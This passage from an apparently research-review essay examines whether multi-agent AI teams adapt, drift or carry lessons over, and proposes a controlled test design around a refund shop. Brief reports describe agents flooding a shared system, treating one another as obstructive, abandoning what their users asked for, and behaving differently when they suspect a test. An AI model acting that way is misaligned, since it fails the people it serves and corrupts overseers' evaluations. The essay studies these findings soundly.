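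A cue isn't enough for recovery either. In *MA-Mesh*, Lee, Kim and Woo (2026) terminated agents at random during a run or corrupted their outputs, and measured the share of affected agents each system identified. Their own system, also called MA-Mesh, attaches a monitoring program to every agent. If an agent doesn't answer in time or repeatedly fails a review, a separate meta-agent creates a replacement. One comparison system uses two remedies from the earlier faulty-agent experiment. Each agent can challenge the messages it receives, and an extra agent, the Inspector, reviews and corrects messages. The table gives each system's accuracy in building programs with a graphical interface, with the share of affected agents it identified in brackets.

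| System | Nothing wrong | Agents terminated | Outputs corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MA-Mesh | 75.3% | 71.1% (100%) | 67.9% (82%) |
| Challenger and Inspector | 68.1% | 4.5% (24%) | 47.4% (86%) |
| EvoMAC | 72.8% | 48.0% (0%) | 63.7% (0%) |
| AgentVerse | 66.5% | 32.9% (0%) | 37.9% (0%) |

With corrupted outputs, the Challenger and Inspector system identified slightly more of the affected agents than MA-Mesh did, but it lost far more accuracy. EvoMAC identified none of them and still did better than Challenger and Inspector. In the original experiment, Challenger and Inspector had recovered up to 96.4% of the lost performance. They helped little when agents disappeared, probably because correcting messages doesn't replace a missing agent's work.

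MA-Mesh clearly benefits from its response, which depends on a cue. A timeout even produces a minimal update, since the system now treats the agent as unavailable. But when an agent is terminated, a timer and the meta-agent handle the whole response without the teammates. The published procedure also has no step for learning from one failure to the next. This is a well-designed reconfiguration, which a company might reasonably prefer to a team that has to work out its own response, but it doesn't show that the team adapted.

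### When the situation changes midway

Terminating an agent changes a team's membership during a task. *TeamTR* (2026) describes a slower version, in which researchers replaced the smallest of three models midway through the team's training. The score on a mathematics benchmark immediately fell by 18% and then gradually recovered. Bedwell's student teams may also have done worse because a member was replaced. In *TeamTR*, the recovery came from further training, so the team didn't work out for itself how to use the new model, although the curve looks like those psychologists draw for human teams after a disruption.

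Most experiments that change the task or the tools midway use a single agent. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) kept the goal the same but changed part of the environment that a successful strategy had relied on. The agents often came across evidence of the change but failed to diagnose the cause and revise their strategy. In *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026), the user added to, revised or withdrew a request while an agent was using a website. Even capable agents often continued with outdated assumptions.

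*AdaExploreBench* (2026) tests agents with unannounced rule changes. Removing these changes raised scores by 6.2% on average. Six of seven models scored higher when given evidence they would otherwise have had to look for, four of them by more than 15 points. Agents seem to be better at using evidence than at finding it.

These weaknesses could matter less in a team, because one member may come across evidence that another would not have looked for, as with the complaints in version C of the refund shop. But a team could also make them worse if its members accept one another's outdated assumptions. Experiments with single agents can't show which effect is stronger.

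There is better evidence that a team can keep what it has learned when its members change. *Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) let teams of coding agents propose rules when they ran into recurring problems. One team repeatedly had trouble combining its members' work and introduced a review of any change to a shared interface. Once a team approved a rule, the rule also applied to agents that joined later.

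To test whether such rules help others, the researchers gave them to new agents working on a different product, without the first team's code or private histories. Software produced by agents without the rules behaved correctly in 25.4% of checks. This rose to 34.6% when agents received the rules as text, and to 41.2% when software also applied the rules to the agents' choice of actions and the checks on their work. Each figure comes from 30 runs.

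This meets much of the carry-over condition, because what one team learned from its difficulties changed how another worked. The gap between the last two figures suggests that agents don't get the full benefit of a lesson just by reading it. However, the problems arose during ordinary work, and nobody introduced an unexpected change to test whether a team with inherited rules would recover sooner.

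## What is known about change in long-running agent systems?

In most experiments with faults or new rules, the researchers know what they changed and when. Operators who run agents for weeks usually don't know this, and may see only that the agents work differently from last month. They then have to decide whether that is a problem. One approach is to measure how far the agents' behaviour has moved from where it started.

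### A score for stability

Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, proposes such a measure, the Agent Stability Index. It has twelve components in four weighted groups.

| Group | Weight | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Response consistency | 0.30 | Similarity of answers to equivalent inputs; similarity of the reasoning path; match between confidence and accuracy |
| Tool use | 0.25 | Which tools the agents choose; in what order; with what settings |
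| Coordination | 0.25 | How often agents agree; how many messages a handover takes; how consistently each agent keeps to its type of task |
| Behavioural boundaries | 0.20 | Length of outputs; new kinds of error; how often people have to step in |

Each component is scored from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfect stability. The analyst averages the three components in each group and adds up the weighted averages:

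index = 0.30 × responses + 0.25 × tools + 0.25 × coordination + 0.20 × boundaries

The first 20 interactions serve as the baseline. The analyst then calculates the index over windows of 50 interactions, and an alarm goes off if it stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row, so one odd batch of cases is not enough to trigger it. The paper gives no rule for converting some of the raw statistics into scores between 0 and 1, so two analysts could get different values from the same logs.

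Rath tested the index on 847 simulated workflows. Groups that had drifted far completed 50.6% of their tasks, compared with 87.3% for stable groups. These figures depend on the simulation's assumptions, so they are not evidence of how often real agents drift or how much drift harms their work. The paper's list of limitations mentions data from financial services and observation periods of up to 18 months, but the methods section describes both as simulated.

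Rath's explanation of drift is still plausible. Agents' outputs become part of their later inputs, through the conversation or a shared memory, so one needlessly long answer can make the next more likely to be long. The shorter checks in version B of the refund shop may spread this way.

### Successful adaptation can set off the alarm

In version C, every component starts at 0.95, and the agents discover that the payment provider rejects refunds above 500 euros. They then pay large refunds by bank transfer and check a day later that the money has left. They use different tools, in a different order and with different settings, so all three tool-use scores fall to 0.30. They also reason differently about each claim because the amount now matters, so the stability of the reasoning path falls to 0.35. The other components stay at 0.95.

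The average for response consistency is now (0.95 + 0.35 + 0.95) ÷ 3 = 0.75, and the index is

0.30 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.30 + 0.25 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.95 ≈ 0.73

This puts the index below the alarm line. The provider's limit is permanent, so the agents keep their new method and the index stays low. The alarm goes off after the third window, and the index classes the group as drifting even though it has just solved its problem.

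Version B may not trigger the alarm. Suppose that as the checks get shorter, the components for tool choice, tool order, reasoning path and output length each fall to 0.65. The index is then 0.85. Other invented numbers could put version B below version C, but the problem would remain. Distance from a baseline measures how much behaviour has changed, and both adaptation and drift can change it a lot or a little.

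Resetting the baseline after each approved change would stop the false alarm in version C, but someone would first have to establish that the change was good. Resetting it automatically, say every week, would be worse. The checks in version B shorten gradually over six weeks, so each week would look much like the one before, and each new baseline would include the shortening so far.

The mistake matters more if software acts on the index. One of Rath's proposed remedies adds examples from the baseline period to the agents' instructions, and adds more as the index falls. This would probably help in version B, because the old examples show full checks, but in version C it would give the agents more examples of sending large refunds to the provider that rejects them. Another remedy clears a drifting agent's context and restarts it from its original instructions. The payment agent would then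 have to rediscover the limit, unless it is also in the notes file.

The coordination scores have their own weakness, because agents that run on the same model may change in the same direction. In an early version of the game-building experiment at Anthropic, 18 of 30 agents independently gave a new branch of the code the same name. If all the refund agents became careless together, their agreement score would stay high. Coordination can also look better because agents have stopped working together. In the later game experiments, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents got most of their changes accepted, but mainly because each kept to its own files.

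An index like this is still useful for deciding when to read the logs, though it can't replace reading them. If it falls, an analyst can go through that week's logs to find out what the agents were responding to.

### Change in groups that were actually running

Anthropic's experiments followed real agents for hours at a time. They measured coordination and output rather than distance from a baseline, but some results concern change during a run.

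The 45 agents that searched open-source software for security flaws found new ones at a roughly constant rate, with no sign of decline. They also built their own tools and began to specialise in particular kinds of flaw, although all had started with the same prompt. The agents therefore reconfigured the group themselves, but it is less clear that this helped. Anthropic compared the group with agents working separately, which were confined to core directories, and judged the two methods comparable per token within those directories (tokens are the small units of text that models produce). The group found more flaws per token overall, with 266 from 27 million tokens against 21 from 6.5 million, but about half of its finds were outside the core directories. The freedom to search elsewhere may therefore explain more of the difference than specialisation does.

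Assigning an organisation from outside made little difference in the game experiments. Groups produced poor games whether they were only told to form teams, were given a list of the teams to form, or had one agent as chief executive.

In another experiment, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They set up programs that requested access 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117. Requesting access more often made sense for each agent as long as the others held back, but the combined requests blocked the system for everyone. Logs from such a run would show the group quickly changing its behaviour in response to a real obstacle, even though the change left the group worse off.

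The clearest case of agents revising how they understand a situation comes from a test in which Anthropic asked three agents to convert the same program, each to a different programming language, without telling them about one another. The agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. In many of the episodes that ended well, they later recognised that their instructions were incompatible, agreed on a truce and asked for a person to step in. Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98% of 120 episodes, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled.

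This comes close to meeting the cue, update and dependence conditions, and more than one agent contributed. The benefit is harder to judge, because the agents started without a common goal and later made one. In one episode they held a contest to see which version of the program ran best, and the two agents that lost gave up what their users had asked for.

Agent systems can now run for a week or more. Lin, in *Towards self-driving codebases*, describes a system at the software company Cursor that coordinates thousands of coding agents. The system became "stable enough to run continuously for one week", and in that time its agents made the vast majority of the changes to an experimental web browser. A system can be stable in this sense while its agents drift, adapt or do both. Developers do see cumulative changes in current models. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* advises users how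 to handle behaviours that include "caution that builds up". This guidance is a reason to look for drift in long runs, but it is not a measurement of drift.

### Who noticed trouble in the Fermat runs?

The most detailed record of a long run concerns the first computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which took dozens of agents 11 days in August 2026. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* combines a timeline with excerpts from the agents' reasoning. (Lean is the programming language in which a computer checks each step.)

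The biggest problem had come in the failed first attempts, when agents lost track of the project and, according to DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026), duplicated one another's work. The platform that solved this came from a research group at Columbia University. Because people supplied the new way of working, this was a reconfiguration from outside, as in version A of the refund shop.

Once the run was under way, the agents caught many problems themselves. Other agents usually checked that a statement was true as written before they worked on it. On the third day, one agent pointed out that another had based a proof on a false claim about a class of functions. The second agent worked through the objection, agreed and dropped its planned route, but noted that the statement it was trying to prove might still be true. At 10:10 a.m. on the ninth day, an agent found a false statement in one branch of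 the proof. The agents corrected it and finished the whole branch by 12:54 p.m.

These episodes involved several agents and meet the cue and update conditions, and the new behaviour seems to have depended on the update. But Claude chose most of the excerpts, generally from important moments, so we can't use them to estimate how often agents caught an error or how long the typical error lasted.

It is also uncertain whether this would carry over to other kinds of work. In mathematics, a single counterexample can settle a dispute, whoever finds it. Anthropic separately tested groups of four agents on decisions such as hiring, where the evidence they all shared pointed to the wrong option and only individual members knew the decisive facts. Mythos 5 groups chose correctly about 85% of the time and groups of the other models 17% to 36%, although a single agent with all the facts was right nearly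 every time. An agent in the refund shop that suspects a limit at the provider is probably somewhere between these two cases, because it can look up rejected payments but can't prove what the provider's rule is.

### Who changed the division of work?

Accounts of the August run differ in how much influence they attribute to people. The timeline describes the agents as largely autonomous, with people occasionally commenting on priorities or offering encouragement. Martin writes that the run relied on direction from a researcher. Both can be true, since a few comments on priorities may redirect a lot of work, but it is unclear from these accounts how much the agents would have reorganised without human input.

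The agents did make some changes on their own. On the tenth day, one agent handed another a step that it had estimated would take weeks. The second agent finished it in two hours and sixteen minutes, mostly because a proof it had written earlier already contained the hard part. The group also revised its shared plan in the right direction, but too slowly to keep up with the work. On the morning of the fifth day, the plan still listed one to three weeks of remaining work on one major theorem. By mid-afternoon the estimate was between a few days and about a week, and the agents finished that evening.

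For the second proof, in November, the developers decided much more in advance. They gave the 1,000 agents a list of 60 statements to prove, the necessary definitions, a one-sentence outline of the approach and 47 smaller results from the August proof. They also chose the hierarchy of one lead and many helpers. During the run, the software automatically sent the lead 19 reminders of the remaining time, each with encouragement to continue.

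The human developers had also redesigned the system to overcome the main obstacle to running so many agents. When they put about 100 agents on a single machine, memory, disk space or processing power ran out, and more than half of those runs had to be stopped or restarted. After finding the cause, they gave each agent its own virtual machine and connected them all through the shared database.

The lead and its helpers may have reorganised many times within the limits of that design, but we can't tell from the finished proof. Success on a hard task doesn't show whether a group adapted, because the group could have followed a good first plan, revised a bad one, or tried so many things in parallel that some of them worked.

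### Were the lessons kept?

The agents in the August run had proved about 2,100 theorems by the second day, more than 10,000 by the sixth and about 30,300 by the end. Their pace rose from roughly 2,000 a day in the middle of the run to roughly 4,000 a day in the last five days. A group that was getting worse at its work would be unlikely to speed up like this. But the increase doesn't prove that the agents learned, because later theorems may have been smaller, and each finished theorem gave the agents more to build on.

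A stored theorem is also different from a lesson about how to work. On the morning of the last day, an agent reported that it had approved a false lemma (a smaller statement used in proving a larger one). Another agent had found a counterexample by calculating a case that the first had only argued about. The natural lesson was that reviewers should calculate such cases.

In the other event, the same mistake occurred twice. At 5:51 p.m., an agent noticed that it had cancelled a multiplication on the wrong side of an equation, where the rule for cancelling doesn't apply. At 8:25 p.m., after a colleague objected, an agent discovered that it had approved a lemma by making the same error. Either the approval came before 5:51, when there was no correction to pass on, or it came later and the correction had not reached the agent that needed it. The agents corrected the individual mistakes, but it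 is uncertain whether they drew any general rule about reviewing from them.

The November run took little more than a day instead of 11 days, used a third as many output tokens and produced a proof one seventh as long. These differences do not show that the agents learned, because the developers had changed the model, the number of agents, the tools and the starting material all at once. Knowledge did pass from the first group to the second, but through the developers, who chose which 47 earlier results to hand over.

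Some systems have a component for keeping lessons about failure. In *Maestro*, a system for writing computer-checked proofs, agents that fail to prove a statement report why. Zhou (2026) explains that an attempt may fail because the agent needs more guidance, the statement is false, or the plan that produced the statement is flawed. A system that can't distinguish these causes will keep splitting a false statement into smaller pieces until its budget runs out. Maestro's coordinator sees the whole proof and can guide the stuck agent, correct the statement, or withdraw that part of the plan and start it again.

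With Claude Opus 5, Maestro proved 34 of 48 recent research-level theorems, while the same model in its ordinary coding software proved 19. This fits the earlier finding that a specific diagnosis helps agents recover more than a general warning does. However, the two systems differ in more than Maestro's failure reports, so we can't credit all 15 additional theorems to those reports. The higher total also doesn't show whether the coordinator handles the tenth false statement better than the first.

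### When the published proof turned out to be wrong

Unlike most long runs, the computer-checked classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom Math completed in October 2026, began with a plan that could not be fully carried out. The original proof is about 15,000 pages long, written by some 100 mathematicians, and Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports 34 noteworthy places where the published arguments had to be resolved another way. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem.

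The group was relying on a published argument that failed, which is about as close as a large project comes to an unannounced change in the task. 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026) reports that the AI system found the error in a 1986 paper during its line-by-line check, along with a specific counterexample. Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, two of the mathematicians whose work underlies the classification, then helped repair the proof with a new theorem.

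The response followed a cue, rested on an accurate diagnosis, had an obvious benefit and came from several contributors. If the team includes the mathematicians and Axiom's engineers, there is a strong case that it adapted. The evidence doesn't show that the agents adapted by themselves, because Axiom's staff directed them for all 24 days and outside experts contributed to the repair. The agents may have been able to find another route alone, but this project didn't test that.

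Sources also disagree about who divided up the work. 虎嗅网, a Chinese technology site, says the AI system split the proof into 108 milestones and about 380 smaller tasks. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, publish what they call "the initial blueprint we gave the agents". Both accounts may be correct, since the staff may have used the system to prepare the blueprint. Visitors to Cureton and colleagues' website can compare the blueprint with the finished proof to see where the agents' work departed from it. To tell whether an agent or a person was responsible for a departure, they would need the messages and instructions from that moment.

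A Chinese project on the same classification is more explicit about keeping lessons and about where the agents' responsibility ends. 韩 (2026), in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, describes FormaTheoria, a system developed by a team mostly from Tsinghua University. It keeps a map of the proof that includes failed routes, so that agents don't try them again. During its longest single run, which lasted 9.17 days, the software condensed the accumulated information hundreds of times. A failure from the first day could easily have been lost by the last without a record outside the agents' contexts. When the system finds something doubtful, it stops and passes the question to a person.

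Recording failed routes is a direct attempt at carry-over, and the design makes it likely that an early failure influences later work. The team reports that its scheduling method was 4.2 times as fast as working without parallel tasks, but that figure measures the benefit of parallel work. To measure how much the remembered failures help, the team would have to run the same proof with that part of the map left out.

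## What test would a deployment have to pass?

Each of the six conditions can be tested in the same way, by comparing copies of a group that differ in one respect. The refund shop is small enough for the whole test to be planned in detail.

### Preparing the copy and the change

The shop copies its five agents, with their instructions, private contexts and notes file. It connects the copy to a simulated payment provider, bank and customers, who write in when their money doesn't come. The operator doesn't intervene. The shop runs several versions of the test, called arms, each of which differs from the others in one respect. Every arm starts from the same saved state and receives the same claims in the same order. A case succeeds if a customer with a valid claim receives the right amount within five days, or if the agents refuse an invalid claim.

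The agents work normally for a while. Then the simulated provider introduces the same unannounced 500-euro limit as in version C.

After the change, the old method has to fail and another method has to work. Otherwise, a team could pass by carrying on as before, or fail because no method works. In the shop, a short script can check both conditions by sending one 600-euro refund through the provider and another by bank transfer. Singh and colleagues built this requirement into the software that generates their tests for single agents, which keeps a change only if the original solution now fails, an adapted solution succeeds, and an AI solver completes the task at least once.

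The shop also needs to find out what the agents believe without its questions alerting them. In *AdaExploreBench*, agents answer questions about the hidden rules just before the change and again at the end, and the software keeps these exchanges out of their later context. GPT-6 Sol identified 48% of what had changed and GPT-6 Luna 10%. The shop can do the same by questioning copies of the agents and then discarding the copies.

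### What to compare after the first change

The full team meets the 500-euro limit and may do anything the shop normally allows. The other arms are:

- **No change.** The provider keeps working, so any shift in results comes from practice, drift or chance.
- **Fixed organisation.** The limit appears, but the agents must keep their roles, tools and communication links.
- **Frozen record.** The limit appears and the agents may reorganise, but the notes file stays as it was before the change.
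- **Imposed reorganisation.** The limit appears, and the software gives this team the division of work that another team arrived at, without the reasons.
- **False cue.** Something looks wrong, but the provider still pays every refund.

The imposed reorganisation tests whether the arrangement works without the understanding behind it. A rule that mentions 500 euros would reveal half the diagnosis, so the software should route the large refunds itself. If this team does as well as the full team, the arrangement alone is enough. The team that invented it may still have adapted, because somebody had to find the arrangement, but the shop could get the same benefit by copying it. If the full team does better, its understanding probably helped with cases the new routing doesn't cover, such as refunds the provider rejected before anyone noticed.

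This arm borrows from the yoked design in animal psychology. In the classic experiment, one dog could end a series of electric shocks by pressing a panel, while its partner received the same shocks whatever it did. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (Schulz, 2026) applied the design to eight pairs of copies of a small language model. In each pair, one copy's rewards in a game depended on its own answers, and the other copy received the same rewards whatever it answered. The copy with control later learned a new task faster in all eight pairs.

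Russell Church criticised the animal version because the two animals are different individuals, and the outcomes suit the one that controls them. Copies avoid this problem at first because they start out identical, but they soon diverge. In Schulz's first experiment, the copies with control gave the rewarded answers in 4,039 of 4,096 plays and their twins in 634, so the two had practised different things. Schulz then ran a second experiment in which both copies trained on identical answers, and the copy with control still learned faster. The shop can't fully reproduce the second experiment, because a team that works out its own reorganisation also gets practice in reorganising.

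Schulz also trained reference copies that received no rewards in the game, and they learned about as fast as the yoked copies. So the difference came mostly from the benefit of having control, not from harm caused by lacking it. In the shop, the team with the fixed organisation is the reference. If the team with the imposed arrangement did worse, being rearranged without explanation would itself be harmful.

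A good false cue is realistic and harmless. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026) uses changes that leave a tool's meaning intact, such as renamed fields, outdated examples in the description and unneeded extra tools. The simulated provider could rename its status field, or three customers could complain about refunds that went to an account they had forgotten. A two-hour failure would be a harder test. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026) reports that leading models learned unfamiliar tools well but had trouble with both lasting changes and temporary failures.

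A team can investigate a false cue and still pass if it then returns to its normal work, but it fails if it reorganises as readily as it does after a real change. The shop should also compare the team's speed and success after a false cue with those in the arm without a change, since needless vigilance considerably reduced the kitchen teams' output.

### A second change and some new members

Testing for carry-over requires another disruption, related to the first but not solved by the same fix. For example, the provider could start rejecting refunds to one type of card. Sending large refunds by bank transfer wouldn't help, but comparing the rejected payments and checking that money has left would.

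The comparison group needs as much practice as the experienced team, but without the earlier limit. Otherwise, the shop could mistake the effect of practice for a lesson about adapting. The spaceship experiment by Georganta and colleagues had such a group. It also rotated the order of the three surprises so that no one order could explain the result.

If the experienced team recovers faster, the shop can check why by taking the lesson away. *Use and Disuse* (2026) describes a clean way to do this, in which two versions of an agent answer questions from copies of the same stored memory, but one has lost the tool for looking things up. Deleting an entry is less clean because, as *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) points out, records of work done under the lesson's influence remain, and an agent can derive the lesson from them again. In the refund shop, old case files would still show the daily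 payment check after the entry that introduced it was deleted.

The lesson may also be in the agents' private contexts. *When Errors Become Memories* (2026) separates two similar routes by feeding an error into an agent's memory, into the next question, into both or into neither. The shop could likewise run four copies that combine the earlier or later notes file with the earlier or later private contexts. If only the copies with the later contexts recover quickly, the lesson is in those contexts, where a replacement agent couldn't find it.

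To test the team-level condition, the shop replaces everyone but the coordinator with four simple programs and reruns the first change. The programs do the routine work and follow instructions, but never report or suggest anything on their own. If the group recovers just as well, the coordinator did all the assessing.

Before the variant, the shop can also give the experienced team a new coordinator that has the same model and instructions but no history. If the model were different, a slower recovery could just mean that the new coordinator is less capable. *Leadership as Coordination Control* similarly compares coordinating policies while keeping the team structure, model and budget the same. *From Experience to Strategy* (2025) did the reverse, keeping a store of strategies while replacing GPT-4o with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The store still helped, so lessons in a well-kept record can remain useful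 after the agent that used them is replaced.

| Comparison | Condition | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Real change and false cue | Cue | The team reorganises equally often after both |
| Agents' answers before and after the change | Update | They keep the old explanation or adopt one that doesn't fit |
| Full team and frozen record | Dependence | Both recover equally well |
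| Full team and imposed reorganisation | Dependence | Both do equally well |
| Full team and fixed organisation | Benefit | The full team does no better |
| Experienced and practice-only teams on the variant | Carry-over | The experienced team recovers no faster |
| Full team and coordinator with simple programs | Team level | Both recover equally well |

Some of these results would rule out less than they seem to. If a team recovers equally well with its record frozen, that would show only that the recovery didn't depend on the notes file, since the members may have told one another about the limit in messages. To rule out dependence on the diagnosis, the shop would also have to block or falsify it in the messages. A team could also match its fixed-organisation copy by solving the problem within its existing roles, which is adaptation without reconfiguration. The shop could detect this by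 comparing both teams with one that carries on as before.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. About 45% of the test claims are valid refunds above 500 euros, a higher share than in normal business. Before the change, the team succeeds on 90% of cases. If it kept working the old way afterwards, it would fail on nearly all the large refunds, and its success rate would fall to about 50%. Each arm has 100 independent tasks after the change.

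| Arm | Success after the change | Full team's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed organisation | 50% | 35 points, give or take 12 |
| Frozen record | 60% | 25 points, give or take 12 |
| Imposed reorganisation | 62% | 23 points, give or take 12 |
| Full team | 85% | – |

For two arms with success rates p and q and n tasks each, the usual 95% margin is

margin = 1.96 × √[p(1 − p)/n + q(1 − q)/n]

For the full team and the team with the frozen record, this gives

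1.96 × √[(0.85 × 0.15)/100 + (0.60 × 0.40)/100] ≈ 0.12

The gain from updating the record is probably between 13 and 37 points, so there is good evidence of a gain, but its size is uncertain. The two-point difference between the frozen record and the imposed reorganisation is well within its margin of error of about 14 points. The shop can't tell whether the full team has recovered completely, since the difference between 85% and 90% is also within the margin of error.

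The leads of 25 and 23 points can't be added together. The teams in both arms may not know why large refunds fail, in which case the two comparisons partly measure the same loss.

For the variant, the shop counts how many affected refunds a team handles before it begins a run of five successes. Suppose the experienced team needs 4 tasks and the practice-only team needs 20. If blocking the old lesson raises the experienced team's count to nearly 20, the lesson explains most of the gain. If the count stays at 4, the gain came from something else the team carried over. The shop should also record the size of the initial drop in performance, because the growth model used for human teams treats that drop separately from the speed of recovery.

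### Why the shop has to repeat whole runs

The margin of 12 points applies only if the 100 tasks are independent, and 100 refunds handled by one team are far from independent. In one run, a checking agent might happen to compare the right two payments on the first day and write "limit at 500 euros" in the notes file, after which nearly every large refund succeeds. In another run, the same agent might wrongly blame expired cards, and nearly every large refund would fail for a week. Most of the difference between the runs comes from this one diagnosis, however many refunds follow it.

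Statisticians correct for this with the formula

effective number of tasks = N ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × r]

where N is the total number of tasks, m is the number in each run and r is the correlation between tasks in the same run. With five runs of 20 tasks and a correlation of 0.3, the 100 tasks are worth only about 15 independent ones. The margin grows from 12 points to about 31, so a lead of 25 points could easily be chance. To get back to 12 points, the shop would need about 34 runs of 20 tasks in each arm. Alternatively, it could start 100 separate copies per arm and score a single refund in each, at the same point after the change.

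Experiments with agent memory show the same dependence. Task order can affect only an agent that remembers what it did. In *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026), an agent without memory scored 52.4% in each of two runs with different task orders, while the best agent with memory scored 55.7% in one run and 58.1% in the other. *Memory as a Controlled Process* (2026) attributes more of the variation between runs to task order (a standard deviation of 1.8 points) than to randomness in the model's answers (1.1 points).

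In *When Does Experience Memory Help Closed-Loop LLM Driving Agents?*, Jia and Li (2026) let an agent collect experience in eight practice drives in a simulator, froze its memory and tested it on 100 other drives. With two different memory systems, the agent avoided collisions in 67% and 66% of the test drives, compared with 51% without memory. Jia and Li then repeated the procedure with nine other sets of practice drives. Both systems did worse than no memory every time, and the average loss over all ten sets was about 20 points.

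The 100 test drives made the first result look reliable, but they all depended on the same eight practice drives. The shop would make the same mistake if it let one team learn about the limit and then tested that team on hundreds of refunds. These tests used GPT-4o-mini, an old and weak model, and a stronger one drove almost perfectly without memory. But the learning phase would still need to be repeated with a stronger model.

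*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) has 480 test episodes in each data set, but they come from only 15 agents, so the paper repeats its analysis using one average per agent. It bases its conclusion on the data set in which the effect remained in this second analysis. The shop should likewise calculate one result per run and compare the runs.

The test should also compare repeated runs of the full team with nothing changed, to show how much the results vary on their own. In *One Run Is Not Enough*, Renor (2026) ran a small coding agent twice on 48 tasks without changing anything, and 9 of the tasks (19%) had a different outcome. Renor was testing a reminder that puts the agent's last finding back into its context after the software has shortened that context. The success rate with the reminder was 8.3 percentage points higher on the first 48 tasks but 10 points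 lower on 50 new ones. Over all 98 tasks, the agent solved 47 with the reminder and 48 without it. The design could reliably detect only effects of about 12 points or more, so a smaller benefit remains possible.

Renor wrote down the rules for the analysis before seeing the results. The shop should likewise write down in advance how large a lead it requires and how many runs it will do. Otherwise, with seven comparisons, it could find a favourable one by luck.

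### Removing memory from agents

Researchers have already run parts of this test, mostly on single agents and usually without changing the situation. The closest to a frozen record is an experiment in *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (Luo, Mao and colleagues, 2026), which trained a small model to save notes in files during long tasks. The first time the software cleared the agent's context, the researchers either blanked the files or replaced them with notes from another task. Average success fell by 14.1 points with blank files and by 11.5 with the wrong notes. Because success fell even when the files contained notes, the agents must have used the notes' content.

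In other experiments, the effect of memory ranges from large to undetectable. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, cites a result in which an agent's completion rate on tasks that built on earlier sessions fell from over 80% to about 45% when researchers replaced its active memory with a long context. *mini-psych-agent* (2026) found a smaller gain from memory, averaging 0.075 on a scale from 0 to 1 across 17 psychological tasks. In *Multimodal Filesystem Memory For Long-Horizon Embodied Agents* (2026), which used GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, scores fell when researchers removed stored images, the index or the procedures that the agents had written.

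There is less evidence for groups. *DPBench* (2026) tested five agents that competed for shared resources. When the agents had a memory of their last few steps, they blocked one another completely in 80% to 90% of runs, compared with 90% without memory. Each version had only 20 runs, too few to rule out a moderate benefit. Li and colleagues' household agents did work faster with an evolving list of tips, but neither experiment introduced a change that the agents had to discover.

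A frozen record can also work better than an updated one. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-5.4 repeatedly rewrite its lessons from a set of visual puzzles, with the correct solutions available. Over ten complete runs, its accuracy was 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one round of rewriting and 38.5% after ten. On a smaller set of puzzles, the model kept a perfect score when it drew its lessons from all of them at once, but scored much lower when it updated the lessons after each puzzle.

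Newer models that managed their own memory improved first and then got worse. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% without memory to 58%, then fell to 48% by step 400. The result of the frozen-record arm could therefore depend on when the shop freezes the file. If the notes are at their best just before the change, the frozen copy has an advantage unrelated to the provider's limit. Running a frozen copy without a change would show the size of this advantage.

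Repeated exposure is harder to find in the literature on agents. *Evo-Memory* (2025) gives agents long sequences of tasks and lets them update their memory between tasks. Its figures show rolling averages of success, which the paper warns are not learning curves. Even a rising average would not show that an agent had become better at handling surprises. *Toward User-Conditioned Evaluation of Personal LLM Agents under Temporal Interventions* (2026) notes that nobody had tested how agents adapt to a changed tool when their memory still describes the old one. The refund agents are in this position on the day after the limit appears, because every entry in their notes file assumes that the provider pays.

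### How the test could mislead

Freezing the notes file may disrupt more than learning. If the agents also use the file to claim cases, two of them may work on the same refund, and success will fall for a reason unrelated to the limit. Li and colleagues have a similar problem because they removed the reflection and fixed the message format at the same time. The shop should freeze only the entries about how to work and keep the list of open cases editable. Even then, an agent may notice that its new entry has disappeared and spend time investigating.

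Adding memory also has side effects. In Renor's experiment, memory added about 2,000 tokens to every request, so on one of the computer systems the software shortened the agent's context 45 times instead of 23. In two runs, an agent with memory submitted the same finished work about 400 times.

A useful check is to replace the new entries with irrelevant text of the same length. Jia and Li found that such filler raised the share of collision-free drives to 80%, more than either memory system achieved, apparently because it made the agent brake earlier. With a single sentence telling the agent to drive defensively, the share reached 98%. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) tested a memory about houseplants on agents that cited news sources and found no detectable overall effect across six models, though two of them seemed to respond to it. Since filler can help, harm or do nothing, the shop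 has to measure the filler's effect on the agents it uses.

If results change when the memory changes, that also doesn't show that the agents used the relevant fact. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of models that control robots, memory gave a modest benefit when the robot temporarily couldn't see. But resampling the memory didn't change detectably more outcomes than permuting it. To test whether the agents used the 500-euro figure in the notes file, changing that figure would be more direct than removing or shuffling entries.

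Agents may also recognise the test. *HiMPO* (2026) gave an agent false evidence without labelling it as corrupted, because a trained agent might spot the label and refuse to summarise the passage. A simulated provider called "TestPay", or customers who all write in the same style, could also reveal the test. Agents that suspect a test may look harder for trouble than they normally would, and the shop would then overestimate them. The false-cue arm gives some protection, since agents that are too alert should overreact there as well, but it doesn't help if they work out which kind of test they are in.

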